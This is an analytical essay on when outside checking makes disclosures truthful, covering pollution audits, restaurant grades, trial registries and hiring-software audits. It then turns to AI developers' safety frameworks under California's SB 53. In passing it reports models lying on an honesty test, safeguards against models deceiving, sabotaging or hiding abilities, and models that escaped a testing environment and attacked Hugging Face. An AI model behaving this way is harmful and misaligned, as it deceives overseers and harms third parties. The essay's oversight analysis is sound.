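This problem is harder in AI safety because new dangers can appear within months. But even a law that lets developers choose their tests could require the same facts about each one: the model version, the number of trials, the result, and the result that would have stopped the release. An open question about dangers the tests do not cover could then reveal ones that nobody had thought to list, which is what risk factors do best.

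## Does outside checking make disclosures truthful?

A disclosure can be precise and still false, as some plants' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory apparently were. Lawmakers often respond by requiring an outsider to check disclosures, but outsiders can be careless, and some depend on the company they check for their income. The rules for factories in India, restaurants in Los Angeles, clinical trials and hiring software differ on who checks, who pays and what happens to those who fail, so comparing them gives some idea of when checking works.

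### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's chimney gases and wastewater, and reports the readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

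In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old rules. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees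 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

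The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors signing up for the experiment. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

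Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

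Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, apparently because they had the most to fear from honest audits. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

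The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. They argue, plausibly, that each would be weak alone. Auditors who still depended on plants for work could take a higher fee and keep lying, and repeat measurements would achieve less if auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and the pollution auditors reported jumped at the same time. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new system became eligible at once.

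Honest auditors can't correct disclosures that are never made, and the new rules also did nothing about plants that submitted no audit. About three in ten plants submitted none each year, with no clear difference between the two groups. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old rules these included some of the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The estimate rests mostly on rough assumptions about the harm from pollution. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the research, the regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one.

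India's national government has since copied part of the design. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits that a company assigns to an auditor, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

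### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles County work for the government, so they don't need restaurants to hire them. They had inspected kitchens for years before restaurants had to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing standard letter-grade cards, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display them in the window. Inspections continued much as before, so the change is a test of the effect of publishing results that officials were already collecting.

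Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Customers also seemed to pay attention to the grades. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B.

Restaurant hygiene scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient. An inspector may hesitate to mark a restaurant just short of an A when the lower grade will drive away customers. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which inspectors did not control, and found that the grade cards reduced them by about 20%, based on a comparison with the rest of California.

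The illness finding became one of the most influential results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after it was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified.

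Ho and colleagues then showed that the finding does not hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch, had hit the south of the state before grading began. Cases were already falling when the cards appeared, and they fell in neighbouring counties too. In 1998, the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, they found the same "effect".

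In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019), Jin and Leslie accept that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the decline in the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reply that this is unlikely in such a large region, since San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. The timing doesn't fit either. The decline began in 1994, and the supposed effect of the cards appeared everywhere at once in early 1998, although inspectors needed months to reach more than 20,000 restaurants. The egg ranch explains the decline much better than the cards do.

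Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards may well have changed where people ate. But without the illness result, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Inspectors made about 75,000 visits that year, so the system did not lack checking. A second inspector who repeated a random sample of visits without knowing the first score would have helped.

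Inspectors can also differ in strictness even when nobody pressures them. Ashwood, Elias and Ho designed a restaurant grading system for Seattle and the surrounding county that averages up to four inspections and then ranks restaurants (*Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, 2021). The system reduced unwarranted differences between areas and made grades better at predicting later results. Patent examiners, who are also independent of the people they check, differ in strictness in a similar way.

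### Missing results from clinical trials

Since 2007, US law has required the organisations behind many trials of drugs and medical devices to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. They usually have a year from the trial's primary completion, roughly when they finish collecting the main data. Because they must also register the trials, officials can work out which results are missing.

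The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty to submit clinical trial results, found that results were missing for 29.6% of eligible trials, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). This figure doesn't show which results are missing. If organisations are more likely to withhold disappointing results, a doctor who relied on the register would think that treatments worked better than they do. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* also raises the concern that missing results can skew the evidence.

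The penalties look serious, but the FDA has to take several steps before it fines anyone. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary, lists fines of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding and the loss of federal research grants. Clinical Leader reports that fines can reach $10,000 per day. According to the FDA's page *ClinicalTrials.gov*, the agency first sends a "pre-notice" that invites the organisation to correct the problem, then reviews the case again before it may issue a formal notice of noncompliance.

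The FDA seldom issues formal notices over missing results. By the spring of 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and issued eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog. A rough calculation shows how weak the threat of a fine is. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose results seemed to be missing or had not completed a quality review. If a similar number were at fault in a typical year, eight formal notices in about five years would give each of them less than a one in a thousand chance of receiving one in any year. Even if every notice had led to a $10,000 fine, the expected penalty would have been about $7 a year. Any daily fines the FDA imposed would raise that amount.

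The FDA has chosen this approach deliberately. In its *Citizen Petition* (2023), the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the agency to issue more notices and fines, and to publish the pre-notices. The FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The reminders of March 2026 were not formal enforcement either. A spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* called them "targeted outreach designed to promote voluntary compliance".

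Still, about 70% of eligible trials did submit results, and an expected fine of $7 is too small to explain that. Some organisations probably comply because they employ staff to do it, or because they would be embarrassed to appear on a public list. As with Japan's mild rule on prior art, a duty with hardly any penalty can still produce substantial disclosure. Researchers can only guess whether regular fines would bring in the remaining 30%, because they have no period of strict FDA enforcement to compare with.

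### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool's use. The city has been able to enforce the law since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system.

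The law requires a specific number. An auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, auditors flag ratios below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. Anyone with the same data could repeat the calculation.

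Few employers seem to publish audit reports. For a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had students look for the required documents from 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves, at least at first, whether theirs do. If an employer has published nothing, a job applicant can't tell whether it doesn't use such software, uses it but believes that a manager makes the real decision, or is hiding a bad result.

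The unravelling argument fails here because applicants don't know whether there is any software to audit. Silence can be hard to interpret even when everyone knows that a result exists. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, that could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online, and found that they did so after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with a comfortable A were less likely to post it than those that barely earned one, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves.

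The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to find employers that broke the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the department's first two years of enforcement were "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble identifying violators that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release on the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

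The department had also missed problems in audits that employers did publish. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software company's summary, reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one compliance issue. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these may turn out to be minor or mistaken, but the gap is too wide to be explained by borderline cases.

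The department had relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years. This may be partly because complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, operators sent only three to the right place. The main problem, though, is one a better helpline wouldn't fix: applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 per day, which would add up quickly for an employer the city caught. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more reviews that don't wait for a complaint.

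### What a check needs

The best evidence that auditors should not depend on the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, where some audit firms reported more honestly once their pay no longer came from the plants they audited. Illinois's audit law for AI developers is closer to Gujarat's old rules, because it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. But independence is not enough. New York City officials overlooked problems in the 32 bias audits, though they had no obvious financial reason to. Poor training or lack of time can produce the same flawed reports as a conflict of interest.

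Rechecking catches both dishonest and careless checkers, and rechecking only a sample keeps the cost down. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the measurements, because auditors who don't know which readings will be repeated have a reason to be careful with all of them. Rechecking also lets outsiders judge whether the audit system works. Without the repeat measurements, the old audits would have seemed to prove that nearly every plant kept its airborne particles within the limit.

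However, a recheck works only if two honest people would get roughly the same answer. Gujarat's engineers could show that an auditor was wrong because both measured the same pollutants at the same point in the plant, using the same method. If the auditor had instead certified that the plant's pollution controls were "appropriate", an engineer who disagreed could only have offered a different opinion. The law also has to define who must disclose. The FDA could write to 2,200 companies and researchers because it had a register of trials, while New York had no list of employers that used hiring software.

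The evidence on penalties is weaker, because none of these cases compares similar firms under strict and lenient punishment. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up most and were punished most severely, but they also had the most pollution to remove, and perhaps the cheapest ways to remove it. The clinical trials show more clearly that a large maximum fine does not guarantee full compliance when the agency hardly ever starts the process that leads to a fine. Until the Attorney General begins to bring cases, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation will therefore be a poor guide to how developers behave.

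## Are AI safety frameworks specific enough to hold a developer to?

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to follow the safety framework it writes, so the wording of that framework largely determines how much the developer must do. Outsiders can check only some of the promises in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

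OpenAI's promise about revisions to its framework is easy to check. It says that the changes in any material update, and the reasons for them, will be "documented in a changelog and published within 30 days of the update". Anyone who saves a copy of the framework can compare it with the next version, look for the changelog and count the days. OpenAI also writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks" from its models, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI alone decides which mitigations are appropriate. The promise about revisions adds very little to OpenAI's obligations, because SB 53 already requires much the same.

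The descriptions of danger in OpenAI's framework are more specific than a word like "appropriate" but less specific than a deadline. The framework describes three tiers of ability in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. An outsider with access to the model could gather evidence on whether it can do this.

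But OpenAI uses the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and sets none for harmful manipulation. It tests models against scores it sets in advance but doesn't publish, and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". It also doesn't list any safeguards that a particular tier would trigger, so a reader who learned that a new model had reached the second tier would know something about the model's abilities but not what OpenAI had promised to do about them.

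### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Other developers' frameworks have similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies and measures risks, decides how much risk to accept, and responds to risks, as well as who inside the company is responsible. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute individual scores.

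Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The room for improvement was largest in governance, where such a developer would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because developers can copy governance from older industries, while the methods for measuring AI risks are still being developed.

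All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. Most developers scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Instead of describing safeguards against loss of control, developers typically described research they hoped to do. They also tended to leave themselves the most freedom where a commitment would be most burdensome, writing that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development.

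A score of 18% can reflect missing practices as well as vague wording. Many of the criteria ask whether a developer has some practice at all, so a developer with no executive in charge of risk loses points however exact the rest of its framework is. The scoring also required judgement, and the standard is demanding for a young industry. The standard comes from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so developers might reasonably object that the scoring isn't independent of the standard.

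The result on risk tolerance is better evidence of vagueness than the overall scores, because that criterion assesses whether the developer has set a measurable limit. It supports the prediction that most frameworks would not specify a definite consequence for a specific result on a named test. But the scores date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law changed anything.

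### What changes between versions

A framework may also start out specific and lose its detail later. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven developers had released at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version of a pair. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however loosely, so "we will test" and "we may test" both count.

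Zhu treated a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force did not count.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Sometimes the account only partly identified a change, for example by mentioning a group of safeguards without saying that the developer had loosened them. If there are M material changes, and the account partly identifies P of them and misses S altogether, the "silent revision rate" is:

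strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

For example, Anthropic made 86 material changes to its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when it released version 3.0 in February 2026. In its account of the revision, Anthropic identified 28 of them, partly identified 31 and missed 27. The strict rate, which counts partly identified changes as missed, is therefore 67% (58 out of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes missed entirely, is 31% (27 out of 86).

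Zhu could calculate the rate for eight pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The developers omitted 118 of these from their accounts and only partly identified another 134. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 30%. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

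Longer explanations were not clearly better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long. Google DeepMind explained a smaller revision in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate of the eight, 48%. Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements, at 61% against 70%, but with only eight pairs the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic has published a "redline", a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu checked one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries of the same revision did not identify two of them. Partly for this reason, Zhu proposes that laws require developers to list every material change.

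Readers may not even know that a new version exists. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as spelling corrections. But in one file, Meta deleted the words "match or", so that its whole framework no longer covered models that equalled the most capable ones without surpassing them.

### Which way the changes went

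Developers mostly loosened the commitments they changed. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Zhu's examples include several in which a developer dropped a number:

| Developer and versions | Before | After | Developer's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold: AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its thresholds |
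| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of improvements | Risk report every three to six months | Gave the new schedule but did not mention dropping the old trigger |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Evaluation every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessment before launch, evaluations afterwards | Stated the change |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | No release of a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Stated the change |
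| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | Discussion of improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Mentioned "adjusting" the schedule |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Release only if the model lies less than half the time on a test called MASK | A general risk criterion with "a margin of security" | None |

An outsider could have checked several of the old commitments against a date or a published score, but most of the new ones are harder to check. Some of these changes may still have been sensible. A fourfold rise in computing power is a crude sign that a model has become more dangerous, and a regular schedule may work better.

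The 75% figure leaves out new commitments, and developers added 173 of them. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes, but this is too generous to the developers because even a new sentence about what a company "may" do counts as an addition. One revision by Meta also accounts for 57 of the 173. Still, the 75% figure alone gives too bleak a picture, because the frameworks were gaining promises as well as losing them.

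Weakenings were also harder to spot. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings in their accounts, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to have mentioned weakened topics about as often as strengthened ones, but to have been less open about the direction of the change, as when Google DeepMind claimed to have "sharpened" its thresholds. Zhu doesn't infer an intent to mislead, and points out that the people who write changelogs may simply be proudest of what is new.

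### How far to trust the count

Language models did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass and did all the independent checks. Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded any of the commitments. Because Zhu also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result, the checks mainly show that different models apply the same rules in similar ways. Anthropic is one of the developers in the study, but there is no obvious sign that using its model biased the results in its favour. In the final codes, Zhu classified 93% of the changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's version 3.0 as weakenings, one of the highest shares in the study.

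The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They agreed less on how well a developer's account had identified a change. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on this question was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. When Zhu reviewed the disputed codes, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% is therefore much more reliable than the 30%.

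Eight pairs from six developers is also a small sample. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings would be statistically significant if the changes were independent, but they aren't, because the same people usually write the whole account of a revision. The difference went the same way in seven of the eight pairs, which is reassuring, though one of those seven contained only two strengthenings. The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate was 49%.

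Finally, the count gives every material change equal weight. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and this counted the same as Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework less often. Anthropic explained its change at length, so readers of its account would have learned about the change that mattered most.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Disputes over whether developers have kept their promises show why wording matters. xAI's old honesty threshold was one of the clearest promises in any framework, because it specified a test, a score and a consequence. xAI adopted it in August 2025 and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns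 for stricter rules and tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

xAI's reply, as Gallagher reports it, was that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. The exact number made the dispute possible, since anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%. But it didn't settle the dispute, because the two sides could still disagree about which models the threshold covered. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

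The release of the coding model could not have violated SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. The law was in force by June 2026, when xAI replaced the threshold with its general criterion. It requires a published justification for a material modification, and Zhu found no explanation from xAI. It is less clear whether xAI broke the law, because SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" and applies the term to the framework as a whole, while Zhu's definition applies to single commitments.

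### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an older, voluntary policy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the policy required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

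OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. It said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

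OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Its defence is hard to refute because the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can yet measure well. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

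Several outside readers found the policy unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also thought the wording was clear. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the policy first, which SB 53 allows. In practice, OpenAI decided what its own rule meant, because no independent body settles such questions before a release.

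A similar dispute arose over Google that month. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further evaluations and that the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, the framework's wording was clear enough, but outsiders didn't know which model Deep Think was running on.

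### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint concerned the risk tiers in OpenAI's May 2026 framework. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI did not assign a tier to any of them. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations.

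OpenAI had instead evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. Readers therefore learned something important about the model, but according to the Midas Project, the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control, so the evaluation left this danger out. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation of our approach" and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with particular regulations.

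Both sides can find support in the newer framework. Forlini describes it as committing OpenAI to assign each new model a tier in all four risk categories, with different mitigations for each tier, but OpenAI's wording is looser. The company didn't expressly promise to publish tiers, defined none for harmful manipulation, and reserved the right to use them only where "practicable".

However, OpenAI also said, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it documents the results of its assessments in the transparency report SB 53 requires. A reader could reasonably expect that report to include a finding on loss of control. If a court nevertheless accepted OpenAI's position, a developer could fill its framework with detailed tiers, publish none of its models' ratings and still comply.

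### What California's attorney general did

None of these disputes had led to a public penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

An accident in July 2026 prompted more visible action. Experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was also monitoring the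 rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the attack. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

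The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to comply with its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company took the problem seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has yet to rule on the allegations.

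### Does the law reward vague promises?

Legally requiring developers to keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's framework bars the release of any model that scores above 40% on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. If the developer's next model scores 30%, it can release the model as planned, but if the model scores 45%, it must delay the release, rewrite the framework or break the law. An exact promise therefore constrains the developer only when the score is high, which is when the public most needs the promise.

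Two developers have written separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI designed a newer framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Separate documents let a developer keep its most demanding promises out of the one it is legally required to follow.

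A company might also keep a separate document simply because different laws define risks differently and it wants one text that uses the regulators' terms. Keeping the documents separate also doesn't fully shield the Preparedness Framework from SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the legal framework. If OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the state could sue over that claim. But the state would have to show that OpenAI had misled people, which is harder than showing that it had missed a threshold in its legal framework.

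Microsoft's revision shows more directly how a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary practice. Microsoft changed its review schedule from every six months to every twelve, and the EU's code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Microsoft's changelog gave the reason as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The change affects only one minor commitment.

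The broader evidence doesn't show that SB 53 made frameworks weaker. Of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted, 78% were weakenings in versions published before the law took effect and 72% in versions published afterwards. In the later versions, developers weakened 117 commitments and strengthened 45, which fits the prediction that they would loosen more than they tightened. But they were already doing this before the law took effect, so something else probably explains most of the weakening. They also added 121 commitments, and if most of those are firm, the prediction is wrong.

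Competition is a likely cause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's new policy still promises to delay development when necessary, but only if the company has a clear lead. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that developers would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost of keeping them. On this view, expensive promises would be at risk with or without a law.

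Exact promises can also distort the tests they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a developer that sets the threshold and runs the test can escape a promise by interpreting its results generously, and a more exact threshold doesn't prevent this unless someone else can check the test.

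SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, which should make them less afraid of exact promises. A developer can commit to 40% today and raise the limit to 50% next year. An exact promise then carries fairly little risk, because the developer can usually rewrite the framework before breaking the promise. But the promise also protects the public less, and how much it still protects them depends on whether anyone notices the rewrite. Zhu's results suggest that people who rely on the developer's own account often won't. SB 53's requirement to justify changes hasn't visibly helped so far. The strict silent revision rate was 60% in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed after it, though these are too few pairs to show a trend.

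The maximum fine of $1 million is also too small to be the main reason for vague wording at a company as large as OpenAI. Delaying an important model by a few weeks could cost far more. Developers may worry more about bad publicity, or about lawyers quoting a broken promise in other lawsuits. In that case, lowering the fine would do little to make their frameworks more specific, and raising it could make them vaguer unless the law also penalised vagueness.

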